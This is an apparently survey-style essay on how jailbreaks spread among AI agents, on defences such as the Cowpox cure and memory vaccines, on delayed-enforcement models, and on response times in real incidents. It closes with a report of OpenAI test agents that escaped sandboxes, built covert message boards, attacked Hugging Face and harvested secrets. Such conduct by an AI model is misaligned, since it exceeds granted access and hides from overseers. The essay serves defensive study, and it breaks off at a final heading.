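*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that language-model agents can also infect one another. Its simulated agents chat in random pairs. Each agent keeps an album of recent images and picks the one that best matches what it plans to discuss. It sends the image to its partner with a question, and the partner stores the image in its own album. The attacker gives one agent an image altered so that agents nearly always pick it and so that it makes them produce harmful text.

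The number of rounds an infectious jailbreak needs to spread through a simulated population can grow with only the logarithm of the population's size. In a simulation of one million agents, a single image infected almost all of them within 27 to 31 rounds. By the researchers' formula, infecting a billion would take about 14 more rounds.

Their model adds recovery to the logistic equation. If i is the share of agents infected,

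di/dt = βi(1 − i)/2 − γi.

Here β is the chance that an infected questioner infects a healthy partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, usually because newer images have pushed the harmful one out of its album. The first term is halved because only the questioner can pass on the infection.

If the infection rate β is more than twice the recovery rate γ, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For instance, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that share is three-quarters. If β is at most 2γ, the infection dies out. A defence therefore doesn't have to block every transmission, as long as agents recover quickly enough. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that meets this condition.

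### A cure that spreads like the infection

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, proposed a cure that travels in the same way as the infection. They named it after the mild disease that early vaccinators used to protect people against smallpox. The defender needs to control only a few agents, which is useful if the others run on phones or cars that belong to someone else. The method works as follows:

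1. A Cowpox agent chats normally while a language model checks its answers for harmful content.
2. When the check flags an answer, the agent makes a cure from the infected image or from a harmless one. It adjusts the cure until the agents' image search ranks it slightly above the infected image.
3. The agent replaces the infected image in its album with the cure.
4. In later chats it passes the cure on. A partner that holds both images tends to pick the cure, behave normally and pass the cure on in turn.

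Cowpox is an adaptive layer because it produces a cure only after encountering an attack. Its immune memory is short because an agent loses protection once the cure is no longer in its album, which held ten images in most of the experiments.

The check for harmful content doesn't have to be very accurate, because a Cowpox agent usually encounters the infected image several times and has several chances to detect it. In a separate test, the check misclassified about 15 per cent of answers after one look, mostly by missing harmful ones, and about 11 per cent after three. False positives affect few images because there are few Cowpox agents.

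### What the proof assumes

Wu and colleagues prove that the cure eventually eliminates the infection if it converts infected agents more readily than the infection converts cured ones. Let c be the share of agents cured, ε the chance that a cured questioner converts an infected partner, and η the chance that an infected questioner reinfects a cured one. Under their assumptions,

dc/dt = c[ε(1 − c) − ηi]/2.

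The infected and cured shares can't add up to more than 1, so i is at most 1 − c. If ε is greater than η, the part in square brackets is positive whenever c is below 1, and the cured share keeps rising until it includes every agent.

The proof covers only what happens after a Cowpox agent has met the infection and made a cure. It assumes that the population is large enough for chance to average out, that agents are paired at random, and that probabilities are fixed. It also assumes that agents remember their entire chat history, never recover by themselves, and are equally likely to take up the cure whether or not they are infected. In most of the experiments, however, agents remembered only three exchanges.

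A more practical limit is that the proof doesn't establish how many agents will be infected first. The equations suggest that it could be most of them. While infected and cured agents are both rare, they seldom meet, so each group grows separately. Suppose the infection has reached 20 agents when the first cure appears, and both spread equally fast among healthy agents. The infection will then keep a lead of nearly 20 to one until the two images have reached a large share of the population, when cured agents regularly meet infected ones and the cure's advantage takes effect.

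### Recovery after most agents are infected

Experiments by Wu and colleagues show this pattern. They simulated 128 agents, including four Cowpox agents, for 64 rounds. The table gives percentages of all agents for two attacks, one that altered a border around the image and one that made faint changes to the whole image. The cure was made from the infected image.

| Attack | Defence | Infected at round 16 | Infected at round 32 | Infected at round 50 | Highest share infected | Infected at least once by round 32 |
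|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | None | 62.5 | 90.6 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Border | Cowpox | 27.3 | 63.3 | 1.6 | 75.8 | 91.4 |
| Whole image | None | 34.4 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 99.2 | 93.8 |
| Whole image | Cowpox | 21.9 | 50.8 | 3.1 | 55.5 | 83.6 |

With the cure, the infection had almost disappeared by round 50, but by round 32 it had reached 84 to 91 per cent of the agents at least once. If an infected agent can do irreversible harm in a single round, recovery comes too late for most of the population.

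A few other rows in the same results list more agents infected at round 16 than had ever been infected, which is impossible, so the early figures should be treated with some caution. All four attacks that Wu and colleagues tabulated show the same overall pattern.

More Cowpox agents shorten the delay, because the infection reaches one of them sooner. Increasing their number from one to 16 lowered the highest share of agents infected at any one time from 100 per cent to about 40 per cent. With smaller albums, agents lost the infected image sooner, which lowered the peak, but they also lost the cure and became vulnerable again, so more of them were infected at some point.

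Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. At round 65, the attacker altered the cure further so that it ranked even higher and caused harm again. This second wave peaked much lower than the first. They argue that a cure is always easier to find than a harmful image, because the harmful image has to both rank highly and control what the agent says. But that doesn't guarantee that the defender will find a cure before the attacker finds a new harmful image, and the experiment tested only one new version of the attack.

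### A 2026 re-test and a rival defence

Ma, Yang and Zhang (*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, 2026) re-tested Cowpox on four models while developing their own defence. The infection reached 94.5 per cent of agents at some point with LLaVA-1.5, the model that Wu and colleagues had mainly used, and all agents with the other three. Two of those three have identical results in every column, probably because of a copying error, so the test is better treated as covering three models.

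Recovery speed varied widely between models. At round 24, 7 per cent of agents running LLaVA-1.5 were infected, compared with 67 per cent of those running Qwen2-VL. A defender therefore can't assume that a cure that works quickly on one model will work quickly on another.

Ma and colleagues also object that Cowpox makes agents too alike. Over 64 rounds, the images that agents picked were only 41 to 60 per cent as varied as those picked in a population that had never been attacked. The proof also supports this objection, because it ends with every agent carrying a cure instead of returning to its original state. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the cure can make conversations monotonous.

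In the rival defence, each agent tests itself before it chats by simulating conversations between several invented personalities. A healthy agent picks different images for different personalities, while an infected one keeps picking the same one. If both the images and the replies vary too little, the agent treats itself as infected. It deletes its newest image if the infection seems recent. Otherwise, it repeatedly divides its image album in half and tests each part to find the harmful image.

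With this defence, the infection never spread to more than 5.5 per cent of agents. The self-test follows a fixed rule and doesn't need to learn the attack, so it works as an innate layer with no response delay. But it wrongly flagged about 6 to 7 per cent of healthy agents in a separate test, and clean-up kept only about 81 per cent of harmless images. The self-test also has to run on every agent that needs protection, while Cowpox has to run on only a few.

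If the self-test and Cowpox were used together, the self-test could delete the cure. A cured agent, like an infected one, tends to keep picking the same image, so the self-test would need to be designed to tell cures from infections. It could then slow the infection while Cowpox cures the agents that don't run the test.

### Vaccines in a simulated laboratory

Agents can also spread an attack through ordinary messages. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an unsafe fragment of text can affect the same agent's next decision or become the starting point for another agent. An agent that recovers quickly therefore also helps protect the agents it sends messages to.

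*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested vaccines against this kind of spread. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and an engineer who controls a robot. Soon after work began, they sent one of the other five agents an instruction meant to make the robot cause an explosion. The attack counted as a success if the agents passed the instruction along and the robot received the dangerous commands.

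The vaccine was a false memory of safely handling a malicious request, added to every agent's history before the simulation began. In the passive version the agent remembered refusing the request, and in the active version it also remembered warning the other agents. The remembered requests had nothing to do with explosions (one asked for the laboratory's microscope to be sent to an outside address), so the vaccine had to make the agents more suspicious in general.

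For comparison, the researchers tested safety instructions, also in passive and active versions. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, using 12 malicious messages three times each. They measured robustness as the percentage of simulations without an explosion.

| Model | No defence | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine | Passive instructions | Active instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
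| GPT-3.5-turbo | 86.1 | 94.4 | 80.6 | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 80.6 | 77.8 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 80.6 | 100 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.1 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| **Average robustness** | **76.7** | **83.3** | **90.0** | **87.2** | **87.8** |
| **Average cooperation** | **87.1** | **87.5** | **87.6** | **52.3** | **60.7** |

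A second experiment measured cooperation, the share of unusual but harmless requests that agents accepted. The vaccines left cooperation about unchanged, but the instructions reduced it sharply, which a test of robustness alone would not have shown. With the August version of GPT-4o, active instructions prevented every explosion but cut the share of harmless requests accepted from 91.7 to 16.7 per cent.

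Peigné and colleagues provide good evidence that a vaccine can help, but not for their conclusion that active vaccines are the most reliable defence. Active vaccines did best on average only because of the results on GPT-4o-mini. On the other four models combined, the passive vaccine prevented an explosion in 132 of 144 simulations and the active one in 131. The passive vaccine did better than the active one on three of the five models, and GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly worse with the active vaccine than with no defence.

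All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacks were simple and fixed in advance, so the percentages probably don't apply to current agents. Peigné and colleagues list the use of only one laboratory and one type of attack among their study's limitations.

Their agents also reworded the malicious instruction as they passed it on. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, the infected image stays the same as it spreads, so one cure can match every copy. A text attack changes as agents reword it, which favours broad memory over a cure made for one version. This may be one reason a false memory about a microscope could help against an attack involving an explosion.

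Active vaccines carry a further risk in a larger group. An agent that mistakes a legitimate order for an attack will warn the others, and they may pass the warning on, so a false alarm could spread just as an attack does. An attacker could also disguise an attack as a warning. One of the malicious messages claimed that terrorists had taken over the laboratory and told the agent to notify all the others. Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation one agent at a time, which wouldn't reveal a false alarm spreading through the group.

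## A model of enforcement that acts on old information

A late response gives an attack time to succeed and spread. Delay can also make a defence unstable. If the defence adjusts to what attackers were doing some time ago, it may keep tightening after they have backed off and keep relaxing after they have returned. The number of attacks can then oscillate, even though the same defence would be stable with current information.

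*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, May 2026), a single-author preprint, analyses this problem for institutions that police agents who adapt to them, such as content-moderation platforms and financial supervisors. It does not model an AI immune system. It mentions immune responses once, as an example of a response that starts above a threshold, and its enforcer keeps no memory of particular attacks. But a defence that tightens and relaxes as attacks rise and fall has a similar feedback loop, so the mathematics may also apply to it.

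### How a late correction overshoots

Suppose a platform usually faces 500 attacks a day but has faced 600 for the past several days. The defence adjusts once a day, and each adjustment cuts attacks by half the excess it measured. When attacks fall below 500, the defence relaxes and attacks rise by half the measured shortfall. The table gives the number of attacks above or below 500.

| Day | Current figures, corrects half | Figures three days old, corrects half | Figures three days old, corrects a fifth |
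|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | −50 | 40 |
| 6 | 2 | −125 | −8 |
| 9 | 0 | 13 | −21 |
| 12 | 0 | 150 | −12 |

In the third column, the excess is gone by day 2, but the defence keeps correcting for it because its figures still show 100 extra attacks. By the time the figures show a shortfall, attacks are far below normal, and the defence then relaxes for too long. Each swing is larger than the last. The gentler correction in the final column overshoots once, by about 21 attacks, and then settles.

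If the defence adjusts continuously, the deviation u from the usual level obeys

u′(t) = −b u(t − D).

The left side is the rate at which the deviation changes at time t, b is the strength of the correction and D is the delay. At the longest delay the system can tolerate, the deviation swings without growing or shrinking, as in u = sin(bt). The rate of change of this swing is b cos(bt). The right side of the equation is −b sin(bt − bD), which equals b cos(bt) when bD is π/2, or about 1.57. Deviations die away when bD is below that value and grow when it is above.

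At the limit, one full swing lasts 2π/b, which is four times the delay, so the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late and is strongest just as the deviation passes through zero. Some overshoot occurs well below the limit, once bD exceeds about 0.37, but those swings fade.

Stability depends only on the product of b and D, so a defence that corrects twice as strongly can tolerate only half the delay. Correcting half the excess each day with figures three days old gives a product of 1.5, just inside the limit for continuous adjustment. The swings in the table still grow because a defence that acts once a day has a stricter limit. With a three-day delay, it can correct only about 44 per cent of the excess each day before the swings start to grow. Itkin also found that moving in separate steps made his model less stable.

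### The critical delay

In Itkin's model, each agent either conforms or acts "radically", which pays more but risks punishment. If x is the share of agents acting radically, it changes according to

x′(t) = x(t)[1 − x(t)][a − C p(x(t − D))].

Here a is the extra reward for acting radically, C is the cost of being punished and p is the probability of punishment. The last bracket is the average gain from acting radically once punishment is taken into account. The enforcer sets p from the share of radical agents D time units earlier:

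p(x) = 1 / [1 + e^(−k(x − h))].

The threshold h is the radical share at which the probability of punishment reaches one half, and k sets how sharply that probability rises around the threshold. With h = 0.3 and k = 10, the probability rises from 27 to 73 per cent as the radical share goes from 20 to 40 per cent. With k = 5, it rises only from 38 to 62 per cent over the same range.

The system is in equilibrium at a share x* where punishment exactly cancels the extra reward, so that p(x*) = a/C. Close to that point, the equation reduces to the simpler one for u, with

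b = C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*), where p′(x*) = k(a/C)(1 − a/C).

Setting bD equal to π/2 gives the critical delay:

D_c = π / [2k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)].

With a = 0.5, C = 1 and h = 0.3, punishment cancels the reward when its probability is one half, so x* is 0.3. If k = 10, the denominator is 2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.21 × 0.5 = 1.05, and the critical delay is about 3.0 time units. If k = 5, the delay is about 6.0. The time unit is arbitrary, so these figures cannot be read as hours or days.

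Harsher punishment has a much smaller effect on the critical delay. Doubling C to 2 while keeping k at 10 lowers the equilibrium share of radical agents from 30 to 19 per cent, but shortens the critical delay only from 3.0 to 2.7. In this example, responding more gradually would do more to prevent oscillation than punishing more lightly.

In the simplified equation, the swings grow forever once the delay passes the critical value, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1. Itkin proves that in the full model they settle into a regular cycle. The cycle is small just past the critical delay and widens as the delay grows. This holds for every S-shaped response of the form above, whatever its threshold or sharpness, as long as the equilibrium exists.

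### A simulation with 240 agents

The equation treats the population as one uniform mass. To see whether the effect survives in a more varied population, Itkin simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities of 40. At each of 500 steps an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. The enforcer averages everyone's activity into a single alarm signal and sets the probability of punishment from the signal's value some steps earlier. Itkin compared three kinds of agent:

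- Fixed agents choose at random with probabilities that never change.
- Reactive agents follow a simple rule based on the delayed alarm, their neighbours' behaviour and whether they have just been punished. They remember nothing earlier.
- Q-learning agents keep a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each of 36 situations, and usually choose the action with the highest estimate.

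The table gives the percentage of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway", out of 50 for each combination.

| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 96 | 32 |
| 14 | 0 | 96 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 96 | 66 |

A run counts as "runaway" if the share of radical agents exceeds 40 per cent at any moment in its second half, so one brief peak is enough. The average share over that half did not exceed 30 per cent in any of these runs. The percentage of runs that count as runaway also depends on the threshold. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, it is 100 per cent with a threshold of 30 per cent and 64 per cent with a threshold of 50 per cent. Changing the threshold did not change the order of the three types.

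The reactive agents give the clearest evidence that delay alone can destabilise a population. Every run was stable without delay and 90 per cent were stable at a delay of two steps, but at three steps 62 per cent ran away. When the alarm is low, these agents all become more radical at once. Punishment follows several steps later, they all become less radical, and the cycle repeats.

The design guaranteed the result for fixed agents. These agents ignore the alarm, so there is no feedback loop that a delay could disrupt.

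Even without delay, only about 42 per cent of runs with Q-learning agents were stable. Delay made them less stable, though much less abruptly than it did the reactive agents. Itkin concludes that learning protects against delay because the agents' estimates retain a memory of past punishment, which discourages them from exploiting every quiet spell. That is plausible, but Q-learning agents also choose at random 8 per cent of the time, and Itkin notes that such randomness damps oscillations, so memory may explain only part of the difference.

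Sharper responses made runaway more common, as the formula predicts, but the effect weakened above k = 10. With Q-learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway occurred in 16 per cent of runs at k = 3, 28 per cent at k = 7 and 52 per cent at k = 10. Making the response four times sharper than that raised the rate only to 64 per cent.

Itkin also let the enforcer learn. Instead of applying a constant force of 1, as in the earlier tests, it could choose among six levels from 0 to 2.5, and it was penalised both for radical behaviour and for using force. With Q-learning agents and a delay of six steps, runaway fell from 32 to 20 per cent of runs, while milder oscillation rose from 32 to 40 per cent and stable runs from 36 to 40 per cent. The fall in runaway is only six runs out of 50, which could easily be chance, and Itkin calls the result suggestive. Some of it may also come from the option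 of using more force rather than from learning.

### Averaging reduces noise but adds delay

A defender could shorten the delay by acting on each reading as it arrives, but a single reading may be badly wrong. If the errors are random and independent, averaging n readings divides the typical error by the square root of n. But averaging also adds delay, because the latest n readings are on average (n − 1)/2 reading intervals old.

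Suppose each reading is typically wrong by 10 points, a new one arrives every 0.1 time units, and the rest of the response takes 1 time unit.

| Readings averaged | Typical random error | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 25 | 2 points | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1 point | 5.95 |

In the example with k = 10, the critical delay was 3.0. The enforcer could safely average 25 readings, but averaging 100 would make the system oscillate. An average disturbs the system somewhat less than a single reading of the same age, but not by enough to prevent the oscillation here. With k = 5, the enforcer could safely average 100. A gentler response therefore lets a defender collect better evidence before acting.

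The square-root rule fails when an opponent controls some of the readings. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that a single extreme value can move an ordinary average as far as the opponent likes. A median resists this much better. But if an opponent can alter a fixed share ε of the readings, no method can reduce the error to zero, however many readings it uses, because the opponent can make two different true values produce the same data.

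Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, give a formula for this limit when the honest errors follow a bell curve with typical size σ. For a single quantity, the smallest achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

σ² / [n(1 − 2ε)] and σ²ε² log[e / (1 − 2ε)].

The first expression shrinks as readings accumulate, and the second does not depend on n. If σ is 10 points, an opponent controls a tenth of the readings and the unknown constants are taken as 1, the error cannot fall below about 1.1 points. The defender reaches that floor after roughly 100 readings, and further averaging only adds delay. As ε approaches one half, both expressions grow without limit.

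An opponent can also leave the readings unaltered and misbehave too mildly to stand out. Detectors commonly add up evidence of a change and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes the usual trade-off, in which a lower threshold shortens the detection delay but produces more false positives. This trade-off normally favours the defender. If γ is the average time between false alarms, the detection delay is roughly log γ divided by a measure of how much the readings change. With a measure of 0.1, raising γ from 1,000 readings to a million lengthens the delay only from about 69 readings to 138.

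This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know γ. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that an attacker who knows γ can choose a change so slight that the detection delay grows in proportion to γ. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer would then make detection about a thousand times slower.

To remain this stealthy, the attacker must do less harm at each moment. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studies a steady drift in a continuous signal and finds that total damage is greatest when the drift is proportional to 1/√γ. If the defender makes false alarms 100 times rarer, the most damaging drift becomes ten times smaller.

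A companion paper, *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026), tested delay and classification errors together, using seven delays, four levels and kinds of error, and 1,400 runs. Errors made almost no difference to how often runaway occurred. With either a perfect or a poor classifier, it occurred in about 16 per cent of runs at a delay of six steps and 30 per cent at eight. But a classifier that wrongly flagged many harmless and useful agents roughly doubled Itkin's measure of enforcement costs and mistakes at every delay.

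Itkin concludes that delay and noise are separate problems whose effects add up. That may not hold for a defender who averages readings, because averaging reduces the noise but lengthens the delay. The simulations set delay and noise independently. They also used random errors, so the result does not cover an attacker who deliberately feeds false readings into the alarm.

### When delay is harmless or useful

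Whether delay destabilises a system depends on how the old information enters it. In *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, Alboszta and Miękisz compared two models of a population whose members choose between two strategies, each of which does better when it is rare. In the first, individuals imitate whichever strategy was doing better some time ago. In the second, new individuals inherit a parent's strategy but join the population only after a delay.

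In a game that pays two players 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike, the equilibrium is an even split. When imitation is continuous, the split is stable only if the delay is below π (about 3.14) time units, which is the limit bD = π/2 in another form. In the model with inheritance, it is stable at any delay, because each group of newcomers moves the population towards a mix no further from equilibrium than the population was when their parents played. Old information can therefore slow the return to equilibrium but can't produce growing swings. Itkin also cites Iijima's 2012 work on a class of models in which delay doesn't affect stability.

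Delay can even be an advantage. In *Response delay as a strategy for survival in fluctuating environment*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2018) modelled two types of cell in an environment that alternates between two states. Each type grows quickly in one state and slowly in the other. Cells can switch between types, and they adjust their switching rates some time after the environment changes.

Delay benefited the cells that switched mostly towards the slow-growing type. When the environment changes, that type becomes the fast-growing one, and a delayed adjustment keeps the cells switching towards it for a while longer. In a regular environment, these cells with the best delay did better than cells that switched mostly towards the fast-growing type with no delay.

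The advantage depended on changes coming at regular intervals. When the time between changes varied widely, cells that switched mostly towards the fast-growing type did better at every delay, and delay only hurt them. A defender could benefit in a similar way if attackers alternated between two methods on a fixed schedule, but attackers who noticed this could change the schedule.

### What an AI defence would need in order to oscillate

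For this model to apply, the defence would first have to relax when attacks become rarer. A retrained jailbreak filter normally keeps what it has learned, so attackers must find a new jailbreak instead of waiting for the old one to work again. This can also produce repeated waves of new attacks, but through a different mechanism. A filter would be more at risk if its operators made it stricter after every rise in attacks and more lenient after every rise in complaints about false positives. User feedback also adjusts AgentAntibody in both directions.

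Attackers would also have to notice when the defence relaxed, and enough of them would have to respond at about the same time. Itkin's reactive and Q-learning agents can see the enforcer's delayed alarm, which makes this easy. Real attackers would usually have to probe the defence to learn whether it had relaxed. If they returned at different times, their effects would partly cancel out. A single filter for all users is more likely to synchronise attackers than a separate library for each user.

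Finally, the correction would have to be too strong for its delay. By the rule in the first table, a defence that adjusts daily using week-old figures stays stable if it corrects less than about 21 per cent of the excess each day. To avoid any overshoot, it could correct no more than about 5 per cent a day, which would give attackers more time to succeed during the exposure window. A defence with fresh information can respond much more sharply, as pH does by counting anomalies as they happen.

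Itkin's evidence comes from equations and simulations, not from observing this oscillation in a deployed AI defence. Most of the experiments on AI defences described earlier could not have revealed it, because the researchers fixed the attacks in advance and the attackers never reacted to changes in the defence. Evidence from social media concerns the simpler harm of acting late, rather than oscillation. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) estimates that removing illegal content after a couple of weeks has a negligible effect on its spread.

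A defender could look for the oscillation by recording the number of attacks and the strictness of the defence over time. Near the limit, a full cycle should last about four times the delay, so a defence working from week-old figures would go through a full cycle roughly every four weeks. Attackers may also have monthly routines, so a four-week cycle alone would not establish that the delay was the cause. A better test would be to shorten the delay and check whether the cycle becomes shorter or disappears.

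## Response times in real incidents, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can choose the delay in a simulation, but in a real incident the damage continues while people notice the problem, decide what to do and carry it out. Two well-documented cases are a faulty security update from CrowdStrike in July 2024 and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. None of these companies described its defences as an immune system, but they published enough dates to time most parts of the response.

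### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike makes security software that detects and stops attacks on organisations' computers. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the software combines two kinds of content. Sensor Content, which includes machine-learning models, is built into each new version of the program. Rapid Response Content consists mainly of patterns of suspicious behaviour that engineers write in response to new threats. CrowdStrike sends out these patterns between versions, so customers don't have to wait for new code. Sensor Content works like an innate layer, and Rapid Response Content works like an adaptive layer in which people do the learning.

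In February 2024, CrowdStrike updated its security program to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. Each detection pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no trouble at first because every pattern accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in that field. The program tried to read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

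CrowdStrike had several checks, but each missed the mismatch:

- The 12 automated test cases all used patterns that accepted anything in the 21st field.
- The program that validated new patterns assumed that there would be 21 values.
- CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of pattern with an earlier example, and did not repeat the test for every new one.
- Microsoft's certification process tested each version of the software with the pattern files available at the time, so it couldn't cover a file written later.

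The earlier patterns had worked on customers' machines, but none of those patterns had used the faulty field, so their success was weak evidence that the new one was safe.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update file after 78 minutes. By then it had disrupted more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts so that it can stop malware that loads later. Many affected machines therefore crashed at every restart before they could download a corrected file, and technicians had to remove the faulty one by hand.

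CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) measured recovery as the number of Windows machines running the company's software, as a percentage of the number before the update. The figure was above 97 per cent on 24 July and about 99 per cent on 29 July. Both figures include machines that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that did was lower. Even reaching 97 per cent took about 100 times as long as withdrawing the file.

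CrowdStrike took longer still to repair the system that had let the fault through. It developed a check for mismatched fields on the day of the crash and began using it on 27 July. On 25 July it added a safeguard to stop the program reading past the end of the list, and it planned to make this safeguard available to all affected versions by 9 August. It scheduled a further check on new patterns for 19 August, a month after the crash.

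### What staged release gains and costs

CrowdStrike also began to release new patterns in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each stage to collect data. If machines crash, slow down or suddenly report many more false positives, the company can withdraw the pattern before it reaches more machines. Customers now have more control over when and where they receive these updates.

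The faulty file crashed a machine the next time Windows reported activity on one of the monitored channels, so even a short wait after the first stage would probably have exposed the fault.

Suppose a company sends an update to 1 per cent of its machines immediately, to 10 per cent after two hours and to all of them after four. If the update has a fault that would crash 8.5 million machines, and the company notices it during the first stage, only about 85,000 crash. But when the update is sound, machines wait an average of 3.8 extra hours for protection. In the earlier example of an exposure window, that wait would allow about 18 more attacks to succeed, in addition to the original 374.

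That short wait is worthwhile if it avoids a failure on CrowdStrike's scale. But a worm as fast as Slammer would spread too far during the same wait, so a defender would need either a built-in limit like the virus throttle or an emergency update that does little harm if it is wrong.

Staged release also works only for faults that show up in the data the company collects. A crash is easy to see, but the narrow damage a poisoned update can do to a jailbreak filter might pass through every stage unnoticed. A short trial would not reveal that an update fails to stop the attack it was written for unless someone tried that attack on the updated machines.

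### A repair that held for two days

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in isolated environments and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never intended to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

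| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal service that supplies software packages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test but let it continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload the service, and staff discover the compromise and take the service offline |
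| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a repaired version online and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems and starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
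| 21 July | OpenAI announces the connection publicly |

The first alert in June came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access, but containment took nine days because on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says the incident-response managers did not yet understand why the message board mattered. On 6 July, ten days after the compromise, OpenAI told the service's developer about the flaw the agents had used.

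The repair held for about 47 hours before the agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem when it resumed the tests. It had blocked the route the agents had used, but they found another. Highly specific immune memory can fail in the same way when a microbe changes.

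A further pause soon after the agents returned would have involved far fewer of them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracked the growth of the main message board that the agents used in the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message on the evening of 8 July. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

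### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents first extracted confidential data from its systems early on Saturday 11 July. The table counts days from that date and lists the two companies' responses separately.

| Part of the response | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | By 13 July (2 days) | 20 July, when it found its agents' connection with the attack (9 days) |
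| Containing it | Cut off the agents' access on 13 July (2 days) | Began stopping the tests on 19 July (8 days) and found the last active copy from the research model's family on 29 July (18 days) |
| Notifying others | Public disclosure on 16 July (5 days) | Told Hugging Face on 20 July (9 days) and the public on 21 July (10 days) |
| Changing the system | First repairs by 16 July (5 days) | First new restrictions on 20 July (9 days), with more work still under way in late August |

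Some of these response times depend on which event counts as the start of the incident. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face recovered records of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. The earlier actions include preparations on other companies' systems, which Hugging Face had little chance of seeing at the time. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at that stage, before they reached Hugging Face.

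Discovering and stopping the intrusion took two days, which would be fast for many intrusions but was too slow for this one. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running their first commands on a Hugging Face machine to gaining administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, between Saturday afternoon and early Sunday. To prevent that access, Hugging Face would have needed to respond that same night.

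Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts security alerts first detected the attack. It doesn't give the time of the first alert, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the two days passed before detection. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

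The defenders also seem to have been lucky. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply before the company cut off access the next day. METR could not determine why the runs ended, so the fall is poor evidence that either company's response was working.

Before announcing the attack, Hugging Face repaired the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing its passwords and keys. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. The announcement helped to identify the attacker. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating the alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere.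 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Neither company had enough information to link the alert to the attack alone, so earlier contact might have shortened the nine days.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Stopping a test requires no new learning, unlike retraining a jailbreak filter, so the delay came from investigating the alert, deciding what to do and carrying it out.

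### Missing safeguards and a rule for pausing

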